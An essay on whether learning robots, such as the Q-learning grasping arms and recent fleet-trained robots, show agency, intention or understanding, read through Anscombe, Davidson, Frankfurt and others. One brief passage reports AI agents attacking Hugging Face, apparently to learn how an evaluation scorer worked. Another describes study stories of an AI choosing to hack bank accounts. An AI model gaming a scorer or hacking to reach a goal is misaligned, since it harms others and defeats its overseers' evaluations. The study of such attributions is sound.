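# Does learning to solve a task show agency or understanding?

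## How a robot learns to grasp without being told how

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. A person writes the procedure for adjustment, and most of the program's final behaviour comes from that procedure and the data, rather than from instructions for each case, as in an ordinary program. Such programs now translate, play games, write software and control robots. People readily describe them in human terms, saying that a robot wants the cup, tries another way or knows how to hold it. Whether learning to solve a task justifies these words depends partly on the philosophical question of what acting, intending and understanding involve, and partly on what happens during the learning.

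One convenient example is a robot arm that learns to pick household objects out of a bin, using a two-fingered gripper and a camera that looks over its shoulder. At first the gripper usually closes without catching anything. After several hundred thousand attempts, the robot can pick up nearly everything in the bin, including objects that were not there during training. It sometimes uses a step that no programmer wrote, knocking a bottle over first because a bottle on its side is easier to grip.

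### Two kinds of training

The part of the robot that learns is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a movement command or a score. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the output slightly better by some measure. The designers choose the measure and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but they do not set the weights by hand.

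In supervised learning, the network receives the correct output for each input. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the example of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. During training, AlexNet receives a picture, assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories, and then receives the correct label. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make that label more likely next time. AlexNet's outputs don't affect which picture comes next.

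Reinforcement learning differs on both counts. The system observes a situation and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and observes a new situation that its action helped bring about. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Training aims to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that yields as much reward as possible over the whole attempt. Researchers call the learning system an "agent", meaning only that it receives observations and produces outputs that affect its environment, not that it has a mind.

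If a robot gets a single reward for lifting an object after twenty small motions, the reward does not show which motions helped. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a way to estimate how much each motion contributed.

### How a push acquires value

One widely used method, Q-learning, does this with Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the learned estimate of how much later reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each move the method revises the estimate:

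Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here R is the reward the move just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The bracket is the error, the difference between what the move now appears to be worth and the earlier estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference one update removes.

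Suppose an object lies against the wall of the bin, where the gripper cannot get a finger behind it. The robot must push the object away from the wall and then grasp it. Lifting the object earns a reward of 1, and pushing it earns 0. A grasp at the wall fails, earns 0, and ends the attempt. Let the learning rate be 0.5, the discount factor 0.9, and every initial value 0.

The first time the robot happens to push and then grasp, it updates the value of the push first. The push brings no reward, and the grasp it made possible still has a value of 0, so the value of the push stays at 0. The grasp then brings a reward of 1, and its value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The attempt ends with the lift, so there is no later value to add. On the second success, the push leads to a situation whose best action has a value of 0.5, so the value of the push rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.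 The value of the grasp rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Both values keep rising with further successes.

| Successful attempts | Value of the push | Value of the grasp that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the long run | 0.9 | 1 |

The push gains value although it brings no immediate reward. Grasping at the wall keeps its value of 0, so from the second success onwards a robot that takes the highest-valued action will push first. Butlin describes the mechanism as credit passing back along the sequence of actions. He adds that it can lead a system to prefer an action with a smaller immediate reward if that action leads to more reward later.

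Before the first success, all the values are equal, so the robot has to discover the push by chance or because somebody made sure that its early movements would vary. It stores only a single number for the push. Q-learning is called "model-free" because it compares stored values without predicting, as a model-based method would, what a push would do to the object.

### The grasping experiments

A real robot almost never sees the same camera image twice, so it can't rely on a table of values. It needs a network that can estimate from a new image how likely a movement is to succeed, and training one takes a lot of practice. Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, gathered about 50,000 grasp attempts in 700 hours with one two-armed Baxter robot at Carnegie Mellon University. The robot chose a random point and angle near an object, closed its gripper, raised it 20 centimetres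 and read a force sensor to check whether it was holding anything. These readings served as the labels for supervised learning, so no person had to write them. The network learned to predict which of 18 angles would work for a grasp at a given point, and its predictions guided the robot's choices in later rounds. Random grasps succeeded 8% of the time, and guided ones 38%.

Pinto and Gupta also compared the network with explicit common-sense rules for grasping: hold the object near its centre, close the fingers across its narrowest side, and leave very thin objects alone. Even with the most favourable settings, the rules correctly predicted the outcome of a grasp in only 62% of test cases, compared with 79.5% for the network. When the robot used the network to grasp objects, it succeeded 66% of the time with new objects and 73% of the time with objects from the network's training.

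The Baxter chose its grasp from an image and then carried it out without using the camera again. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) added continuous visual feedback. Its network was trained on about 800,000 grasp attempts, made over two months by between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google, to estimate from a camera image the probability that a possible movement would end in a successful grasp. Two to five times a second, a search procedure sampled 64 candidate movements, refined the search around the best ones over three rounds and sent the top-scoring movement to the arm, so the arm could follow an object that moved. With unseen objects, the system failed in 20% of attempts when each object went back into the bin and in 17.5% when the robot had to empty the bin. A hand-designed system with a depth camera failed in 35% and 51% of attempts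 on the same two tests.

These arms took hard objects between the fingers but pinched soft ones, such as sponges and paper tissues, with one finger pressed into the middle, a technique nobody had given them. They had no comparable way to learn to push, because the training treated all routes to a given final position as equivalent, as if the gripper could not disturb anything on the way. Levine and colleagues acknowledged that this was an approximation and left deliberate repositioning of objects to future work.

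Q-learning removes that restriction because it assigns value to a movement based on the situation it leads to. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a Q-value network on 580,000 grasp attempts, collected with seven robot arms over four months and about 800 robot hours. They then trained it on 28,000 more attempts made with the policy as it improved. The reward was 1 if the gripper ended the attempt holding an object above a certain height and 0 if not, with a penalty of 0.05 per step to encourage faster grasps. The policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects that were not used in training.

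| Work | Attempts | Robots | Success on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | about 50,000 | 1 (two arms) | 66% |
| Levine and colleagues | over 800,000 | 6 to 14 | 80% with objects returned to the bin; 82.5% when emptying it |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 580,000, then 28,000 | 7 | 96% |

The percentages come from different grippers, objects and tests, so the rise from one row to the next is only a rough measure of improvement. Kalashnikov and colleagues did run the 2016 method on their own test, where it reached 78%.

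The 2018 robots became well known for how they reached 96%. They separated blocks that stood too close together to grip, knocked a ketchup bottle on its side before taking it, let go of slippery objects to take a firmer hold, and followed a ball that rolled away. The reward didn't specify any of these behaviours. Most of the evidence is selected video examples, which cannot establish how regular the behaviour was, but two of the behaviours were measured in tests. In one test, the robot had to break up a toy puzzle before any piece would fit the gripper. It succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts, compared with 13 of 24 for the 2016 method. In the other, the experimenters pushed a tennis ball away just as the fingers closed around it, and the robot still got the ball in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25. The numbers are small, though the second difference is hard to attribute to luck. Less impressively,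 the arm sometimes grasped and regrasped repeatedly in dense clutter.

The training data needed to include poor attempts. In a simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a network on 300,000 steps from a simple script biased towards sensible grasps, and the network succeeded 20% of the time. A network trained on the same number of steps from a half-trained policy, which made many more odd movements, succeeded 37% of the time. With 300,000 steps drawn equally from both sources, the success rate was 86%. The script rarely departs from its routine, so its data contain little information about what happens when the gripper does something else.

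### Learning from experience since 2025

Robots now attempt much more than lifting, and few start from random movements. They usually start with a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model first learns by imitating people who operate robots by remote control, and later learns through practice.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The model then made its own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, while human operators sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained until success, and the training procedure used these estimates to mark movements as better or worse. On the espresso task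 and the harder laundry task, training on data from the robots' own work more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Those gains came from both practice and coaching, but in some of the T-shirt experiments the robots practiced without human corrections. Over two rounds of 300 attempts, their completions per hour rose by 50%. In a stricter version, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up, and two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%. So practice alone can remove a specific fault, at least once demonstrations have brought the policy close to success.

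In work from 2026, many robots pool their practice. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots improved one shared policy on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%. The method learns action values from a reward of 1 for a successful ending and 0 for everything else. As in the push-and-grasp example, credit passes back from the success to earlier actions, here over tasks that last three to five minutes, although human operators could still intervene. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their attempts, and two robots that had not helped collect the data achieved success rates between 93.3% and 99.2% on five tasks. The success rate for packing a phone, a task with several stages, rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

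The 96-robot system does not fit neatly into either supervised or reinforcement learning. It computes no Q-values. It trains the policy to imitate the robots' own successful attempts, which is supervised learning, and uses the moments before a failure to find the parts of successful attempts that most need repeating. The correct outputs are movements the robots have already made, and a person decides which movements count as correct by judging the outcome. In current robots, whether training is supervised or reinforcement learning often depends on which component one looks at.

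Some of the progress has little to do with practice. Physical Intelligence claims in *π0.7* (2026) that a later model can carry out tasks that weren't in its training data by recombining skills from other tasks.

### What people supply

The stock description of all this is that computers learn "without being explicitly programmed". Writers usually credit the phrase to Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program improved through play, and often cite his 1959 paper about it. The wording does not seem to occur there. It looks like a later paraphrase, and John Koza and colleagues presented it as one in 1996. Samuel's own claim was more modest: learning from experience should eventually remove much of the detailed work of programming. He gave his program the rules of checkers, a sense of which direction counted as progress and a list of features that might matter, and left it to work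 out how much each feature should weigh. (He did not think that this gave a machine intentions of its own.)

The division of labour is much the same for the grasping robots. Kalashnikov and colleagues defined success and wrote the test for it, which compares pictures of the bin before and after the robot drops whatever it is holding. They designed the network, placed the camera and limited the robot's commands to moving, turning, opening and closing the gripper, and stopping. They chose about 1,000 training objects and had them changed every four hours during the working day. They also supplied a weak initial policy, because random movements earned a reward too rarely for the robot to learn from them. To prevent collisions, they set hard limits on where the gripper could go. Small round objects that rolled into a corner of the bin were often beyond those limits, so no policy could have picked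 them up.

The earlier systems relied on even more human work. Levine and colleagues wrote the rules for when the gripper should close and when it should rise, and the network's predictions only triggered them. Pinto and Gupta started from a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, which raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 76.9%.

In 2018, nobody gave the robot a solution to its task. Nobody wrote code to make the arm tip a bottle over or go after a ball, and nobody labelled any movement as the right one for a given image. The phrase "without explicit instruction" accurately describes how the robot learned its movements, but its designers set the task and defined what counted as doing it well.

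The claim about movements needs qualifying for the newest robots, since their first movements are copies of human ones. These robots also need people at points where the old arms did not. When an old arm opened its gripper, the object fell back into the bin, and a camera could check whether the arm had grasped it. A folded shirt has to be unfolded before the next attempt, and whether it was folded well enough is a matter of judgement. Amin and colleagues therefore relied on people to label outcomes and reset the scene, as did the 96-robot study. Other groups are trying to automate this work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, produce the reset routines and help design the reward. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses models that interpret images and text to run the whole cycle of practice and resetting. If such methods hold up, fewer of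 the items on the list will come directly from a person, although someone will still have to decide what the robots are for.

People tend to describe this kind of training in terms that go beyond these details. Physical Intelligence says that reinforcement learning is the part of its method in which the robot "judges for itself" which behaviours were better. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a network learned from those marks to estimate how far off success was. Whether that counts as judging depends on what the word requires.

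## What agency, intention and understanding ordinarily mean

"Judge" is one of many verbs that report more than a movement. A video settles whether the grasping robot lifted a bottle, but two people can watch the same video and disagree about whether the robot meant to lift it, or understood why the bottle had to lie on its side first. They may disagree about what goes on inside the robot, or they may agree about that and mean different things by the words. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what people mean when they apply these words to one another. Most of that work had nothing to do with robots, so nobody chose the conditions for using the words in order to include or exclude machines.

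### From causing a change to guiding a movement

In the weakest sense of the word, an agent is anything that brings about a change, as when we call soap a cleansing agent. Hyman holds in *Three Fallacies about Action* that the wind literally bends branches and wasps literally build nests. He argues that "build" means the same thing whether Paul builds a shed or wasps build a nest. We assume that Paul knew what he was doing because of what we know about people, not because the verb implies it. Other verbs, such as "murder", do imply intention, which is why a shark can kill a swimmer but not murder one.

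Hyman's distinction is useful for sorting sentences about the robot. "Push", "lift" and "knock over" are like "build" and are as true of the robot as of a person, while "try", "look for" and "judge" are closer to "murder". In Hyman's broad sense the robot is plainly an agent, but so is a falling brick, so we don't need to study machine learning to establish that kind of agency.

Philosophers usually reserve the word for something narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, "agency" normally refers to the performance of intentional actions, a usage associated above all with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that there is a good deal of territory between soap and intentional action. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is a spider walking across a table. The spider controls the movements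 of its legs, and those movements serve to take it from one place to another. If a boy tied threads to the legs and pulled, the legs might move in the same way, but the movement would merely happen to the spider. Frankfurt, as *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* quotes him, held that this is the same contrast as the one between a person's actions and the things that merely happen to a person. (One could reply that spiders have intentions too, in which case the example shows less than he thought.)

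For Frankfurt, a movement is purposive when something guides it by correcting its course against disturbances, and it is the creature's own doing when the creature itself guides it. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, which serves a purpose, but the person does not guide the widening.

Nothing corrected the Baxter robot's grasp once it had begun, but the 2018 arm could go after a ball that experimenters had pushed away, so its movements meet the first half of the criterion. The second half depends on telling a creature apart from the mechanisms inside it. A spider also eats, hides and flees, so there is a whole animal that a leg reflex can belong to. The robot only grasps, and it is hard to say what would count as the robot, rather than a mechanism inside it, guiding the arm.

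Some theorists think that agency at this basic level requires life. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) hold that an agent is distinct from its surroundings, actively regulates its interactions with them, and does so according to its own norms. They concluded that bacteria qualify, because they keep themselves in existence, but that artificial systems did not yet qualify. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same three conditions and concluded the opposite. He wrote that AI systems satisfy the condition about norms "trivially", because people program them to fulfil some goal. But he had described these norms as ones that the system itself generates, and a goal supplied by programmers does not obviously fit that description. The disagreement is therefore about where a system's norms have to come from.

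### Acting for a reason

When people say that someone "meant to" do something, they usually mean more than guidance. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "Why?" about something the speaker did, but it gives a cause of the movement rather than a reason for it. Anscombe's question still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason", but not when the answer is "I did not know I was doing that".

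The same event can be described in several ways, and a person may know about it under only some of those descriptions. In the *Agency* entry's example, someone intentionally turns on a light and, with the same movement of the hand, unintentionally alerts a burglar. In Anscombe's own example, a man moves his arm, which works a pump that fills a house's water supply. The water contains poison, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. If he means to poison them, each answer to "Why?" gives the next description in the series. If he says that he was only doing his job and didn't care about the poison, his answer does not make the poisoning intentional, although Anscombe doubted that a man could settle what his intentions were simply by announcing them.

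In Anscombe's view, the order among the descriptions makes the action intentional, and this order need not match a series of thoughts in the man's head. The intention is not an extra event alongside the movement. Looking inside a robot for a component that does the intending therefore means looking for something she did not expect to find in people.

Anscombe's second claim is that people normally know what they are doing without looking. A man with his eyes closed, for example, can say that he is writing on the blackboard. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry, she held that the question "Why?" does not apply when a person has only noticed their own action, as an onlooker might.

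To illustrate the difference, suppose a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. The robot's Q-values resemble the detective's list, because when a highly valued grasp fails, training changes the value to fit what happened. The designers wrote the test for success, which stays fixed while the robot's behaviour changes.

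Suppose someone asks why the robot knocked the ketchup bottle over. Engineers can reply that a bottle on its side is easier to grip and that similar movements had led to successful grasps. They know this from watching the arm and studying its records. The robot can't reply, but that doesn't settle whether it acted intentionally, because Anscombe also discussed intention in animals, which can't reply either. It is harder to tell whether the robot meets the knowledge condition. The network's task is to put values on gripper commands, and "knocking the bottle over" is a viewer's description. Nothing in the training required the network to distinguish that event from any other useful shift to the left. It may have learned to do so, but no video could show that.

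Adding speech would not be enough, because a robot might answer "Why?" fluently even if its answer had no connection with what had moved the arm.

Biggs (2018), in *Non-human intention and meaning-making*, argues that Anscombe's concept of intention applies to robots. He points out that an adaptive robot can keep an overall aim while changing how it pursues it, and that it makes decisions its programmers did not anticipate. Both observations fit the 2018 arm, but neither bears on whether the robot knows what it is doing, so Biggs has described something like Frankfurt's guidance over a longer period. He also suggests that such robots have responsibility and feel frustration, but offers little support beyond remarking that this would be the most interesting answer.

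Davidson's account gives an engineer something more definite to look for. It says that a person acts for a reason when two mental states cause the action: a desire, or some other favourable attitude towards a result, and a belief that the action will help to bring it about. Together they make the action sensible from the person's own point of view. They also have to cause it in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers have found it very hard to say what "the right way" is.

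The push in the earlier example might seem to have a reason of this kind, with a desire to hold the object and a belief that pushing will free it from the wall. A Q-value merges the two into one number. Ignoring the discount, a value of 0.5 could mean that the push is certain to lead to something worth 0.5, or that it has an even chance of leading to something worth 1. A model-free robot therefore lacks the separate states that Davidson's account requires, one for how things are and another for what would be good. A model-based system comes closer because it also predicts results.

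Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. Other philosophers ascribe beliefs and desires to animals when this best explains their behaviour. Daniel Dennett, whose method is known as the intentional stance, requires only that the ascription support successful predictions. Longin takes the stricter view, and concludes that no AI system acts in Davidson's sense because developers put in whatever representations the system has. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of learning systems, in which developers supply a learning procedure and the system forms its representations in training. If such systems don't act in Davidson's sense, it must be for another reason.

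Michael Bratman doubted that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. In his work from 1987 onwards, he treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to fly to Lisbon on Friday has stopped weighing up whether to go. The intention rules out dinner at home that evening and means they have to work out how to get to the airport. It also tends to last unless something important changes. A desire to see Lisbon has none of these effects, since a person can want both to be in Lisbon and to be at the dinner.

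By this standard, the 2018 robot has no intentions. It chooses again at every step based on what the camera shows, and no earlier decision restricts the choice. Its pursuit of a rolling ball looks like persistence because each new image happens to lead it to move in the same direction. Kalashnikov and colleagues reported that it repeatedly grasped and regrasped in dense clutter, as one might expect from a system that never settles on an object.

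People often act without much of a plan either. Drivers change gear and jazz musicians improvise without deliberating, and some philosophers explain such skilled behaviour as a direct response to the situation that involves no beliefs or desires. If they are right, the robot's grasping may have more in common with human action than Davidson's account suggests. Defenders of that account reply that a driver's gear changes are usually part of something she does intend, such as getting to work. The only larger project the robot's grasps serve is that of the people who installed it.

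### Knowing how, knowing that and grasping why

"Understand" covers several different achievements. A cook knows how to keep sliced apples from turning brown if she can do it reliably, whether or not she can explain her method. She may also know that lemon juice prevents browning, a fact she could have read on a packet without ever slicing an apple. If she grasps why it works, she can connect the facts. Acid slows the browning reaction, so vinegar should work too, and plain water should do much less. Only this last achievement is clearly what people mean when they say that someone understands a subject, as opposed to being good at it or well informed about it.

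Any of the three can occur without the others. A physicist may understand why a bicycle stays upright but be unable to ride one. In robotics, Pinto and Gupta compared a trained network with common-sense rules for grasping objects. A person can easily understand the reason for each rule; for example, an object held near its centre is less likely to tip. Yet the network predicted the outcome of a grasp better than the rules did.

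Of the three, the grasping robot has the best claim to know-how, because it rarely fails even with unfamiliar objects. Reliability alone is not quite enough, since nobody says that a reliable mousetrap knows how to catch mice. But the robot also acquired its ability through practice, adjusts it to new objects and recovers from slips. People usually point to these features when they credit a person with a skill, though they would not be enough for those who think that all know-how rests on knowledge of facts.

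It is undecided whether the robot knows that a bottle is easier to grip when it lies on its side. A person who knew this could also use the fact for other purposes, such as packing a crate or advising somebody with a weak hand. The robot uses what it has acquired only to choose its next movement, and its behaviour gives no sign that the fact is available for anything else. However, a network could contain such information without any outlet for it.

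There is even less evidence that the robot understands why the bottle is easier to grip. A person who understood this would see that it depends on the width of the bottle and the span of the fingers, and could say what would change with a wider gripper. The robot's estimate for a new object may be excellent, but it could produce good estimates for every object without seeing how the cases are connected. Theories differ on how much understanding requires beyond seeing such connections.

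### How technical words pick up ordinary meanings

Researchers rarely set out to claim that a grasping robot has reasons in Davidson's sense, but the words they use tend to imply stronger claims than they intend. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collected seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science. The earliest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. In 1997 Franklin and Graesser defined an agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while two years later Wooldridge defined it as acting to meet its "design objectives". The goal belongs to the agent in the first definition and to its designer in the second. In a 2023 definition, Park and colleagues first describe their agents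 as software that simulates believable human behaviour. In the next sentence they drop the word "simulates" and write that the agents wake up, cook breakfast and form opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that their account does not require humanlike mental states. They add that a robot could find its way around a room without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

An engineer calls the grasping robot an agent in the technical sense and says that its goal is to maximise reward, which is shorthand for how training adjusts its weights. The robot has "learned" to tip bottles in the sense that its outputs changed in a way that increased the reward. Each statement is correct as the engineer means it, but a reader who gives the words their ordinary meanings concludes that the robot wanted something and found out how to get it.

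In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked programmers' habit of giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". As quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and that the researcher is the person most likely to be misled. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding.

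McDermott's test works on Q-learning too. If we rename the reward R, the robot P, and the value of the push G0034, we can still say that G0034 started at 0 and rose towards 0.9 because pushes had come before grasps that ended with R equal to 1, and that P now outputs a push when an object lies against the wall. Without the words "value" and "reward", nothing in this description suggests that P likes anything. But it is still true that P pushes because of what pushing has led to in the past. The test removes the claims that rested on the name alone, so anyone who wants to speak of goals has to argue from the facts that remain.

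The philosopher Wolfe Mays made a similar complaint before McDermott, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), a reply to Alan Turing. Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could do well in an imitation game. Mays objected that Turing had redefined "thinking" but still wrote about decisions, rewards and punishments without redefining those words. He also wondered whether punishing a machine could amount to anything more than switching its power on and off; in today's reinforcement learning, a punishment is just a lower number in a formula.

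### A profile in place of a yes or no

If "agency" covers everything from what soap does to making plans for Friday, asking whether a machine has it may be a mistake. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes rating a system on five dimensions instead. One system may then be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others, with no answer as to which has more agency overall. Most of the dimensions have a minimal level and a more demanding one. The right-hand column below applies them to the 2018 grasping robot.

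| Dimension | Minimal level | More demanding level | The grasping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing goals helps to predict or explain the behaviour | The system works out what to do from separate representations of outcomes and of what its actions lead to | Minimal: it compares stored values |
| Autonomy | The system starts its own behaviour | It relies on learning and develops goals that its designers did not give it | Needs someone to start it, but learned most of its behaviour |
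| Direct impact (Dung's "efficacy") | It affects a virtual world, or acts under human supervision | It acts on the physical world without human help | High within the bin |
| Long-term planning | It has learned that some steps are worth taking for what they make possible | It makes coherent plans over long periods | Minimal: it learned to separate blocks before grasping one |
| Acting for reasons (Dung's "intentionality") | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them | Dung sets no separate higher level | No evidence of either |

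The entry for autonomy is debatable. Dung counts a state as a goal, in the minimal sense, if the system seeks it in many situations and restores it after disturbances. By that definition, "bottle on its side" could be a goal that nobody gave the robot. The entry for planning relies on Butlin's point that reinforcement learning makes a system sensitive to the consequences of its actions.

Whether a system counts as acting for reasons depends on how demanding the standard is. Dung reports Butlin's argument that model-based systems act for reasons because they represent facts that count in favour of an action and choose accordingly. Dung replies that this is only the higher level of goal-directedness. For the fifth dimension, he asks that a system have beliefs it can combine freely and revise in the light of evidence, and that it be able to consider its reasons as reasons. He claims that these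 abilities are sufficient for intentional action but leaves open whether they are necessary. If they were, much of what people call acting intentionally would be excluded, because many everyday human actions involve no such reflection.

The profile clarifies the ordinary word when one person uses it to mean guided movement and another uses it to mean acting for a reason. They can agree on every row of the table and find that they have nothing left to argue about. The profile still addresses the traditional philosophical question, in its fifth row. Someone who wants to know whether the robot meant to tip the bottle needs only that row.

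The other rows fit the ordinary word less well. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have diminished agency because they have so little direct impact on the world. They can do less than other people, but a patient who dictates a letter by blinking does so as intentionally as anyone else, and few speakers would call her less of an agent in writing it. Here "agency" means something like the power to get things done unaided, which matters a great deal for judging what a machine might do but is of little use for judging whether it means to do it.

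The choice of dimensions can also settle the question in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile agency by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They do not include acting for reasons, so a machine could get the top score on every dimension without anyone having asked whether it has reasons. That suits their purpose, which is to work out how to govern such systems. But Mays's objection to Turing applies to anyone who then treats a high score as a finding about agency in the ordinary sense. Some decisions also need a yes or a no. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, points out that a profile of capacities does not determine what type of agent a system is, for instance whether the law could treat it as an agent without regarding it as morally responsible.

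### How people apply the words to machines

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which two triangles and a small disc move around a box with an opening in its side. Viewers generally described the shapes as characters who chased, fought and hid, and explained their movements by what they wanted. Philosophers still cite the film as evidence of how readily people interpret movement in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The film shows that certain patterns of movement are easiest to describe in these terms, and viewers could use them without believing that a triangle has desires. Someone who says the grasping robot is "trying another way" may likewise be describing a pattern in its movement without making any claim about its mind.

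The habit extends to technical reports. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wrote that an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with English-speaking participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a person and an AI system together cause bank accounts to be hacked. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame, how far each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution.

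In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to make money and that the system had chosen to do it by hacking. On average, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss, and 78 and 45 for blame. The next two experiments, each with about 160 participants, varied who decided what, and the third also swapped the roles of person and machine.

| Story | Causal rating of the human | Causal rating of the AI |
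|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

The AI's rating rose sharply when it chose hacking as the means, but rose no further when it also chose the aim. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants still regarded the human as the main cause in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a machine under orders as less free to refuse than a human under orders.

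The last two experiments added other parties. When the story included a developer who had skipped the safety tests, and the user had asked only for money, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. The user's rating fell, while the AI's hardly changed. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, and the AI had again chosen the means, the tool received 78 for causality and the model 69. Participants seem to have given extra weight to whatever was closest to the harm, though engineers might have expected the language model to rate higher because it did the planning.

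These ratings measure causality and blame, so they bear on intention only indirectly. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the written explanations mentioned intention or foresight, and a fifth mentioned autonomy. Participants also rated the AI higher than the user for foreseeing the loss, 68 against 38, although foreseeing something would ordinarily require a mind. But the questionnaire asked for that rating, and participants could not give it without treating the AI as something that might foresee. The stories also described the AI as having decided on the hacking itself. The experiments therefore show what people conclude once they accept that a machine made a choice, but whether the grasping robot made a choice is in dispute.

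A word's ordinary meaning depends on how people use it, so how they use "agent" and "intend" is evidence of what those words mean. It is much weaker evidence that a particular use is correct, because speakers can be wrong about what they are describing. Someone who said a robot arm was trying to reach a ball would withdraw the remark on learning that a remote operator had been steering the arm all along, but the meaning of "trying" would not have changed. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Mays answered that if the issue were only the state of English in 2000, there would be no problem to discuss.

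## Whether a learned goal belongs to the machine or to its designers

When a hidden operator steers a robot arm towards a ball, the operator is the one trying to reach it. Nobody steers the grasping robot during an attempt, but people built it, wrote its test for success and ran its training. Perhaps these people are operating it indirectly, and any aim in its behaviour is theirs. This idea is older than the first working computer, and since the 1950s the argument about it has centred on machines that learn.

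### The dispute over the checkers program

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said that machines often took him by surprise, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from an instruction. This is a weak reply, since a long sum can surprise the person doing it without being original. He made a better point when he asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching. He also made a better point when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and expected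 its teacher to know very little about what happened inside it. Lovelace's remark fits such a machine badly, because the teacher would not have known how to order it to do what it ended up doing.

Samuel's checkers program at IBM soon provided a working example. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought such programs refuted the view that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Wiener (1960) explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by features such as the pieces it would gain, gives each feature a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine periodically reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would best fit the wins rather than the losses. It then plays on with the new weights, so a trick that used to beat it may stop working.

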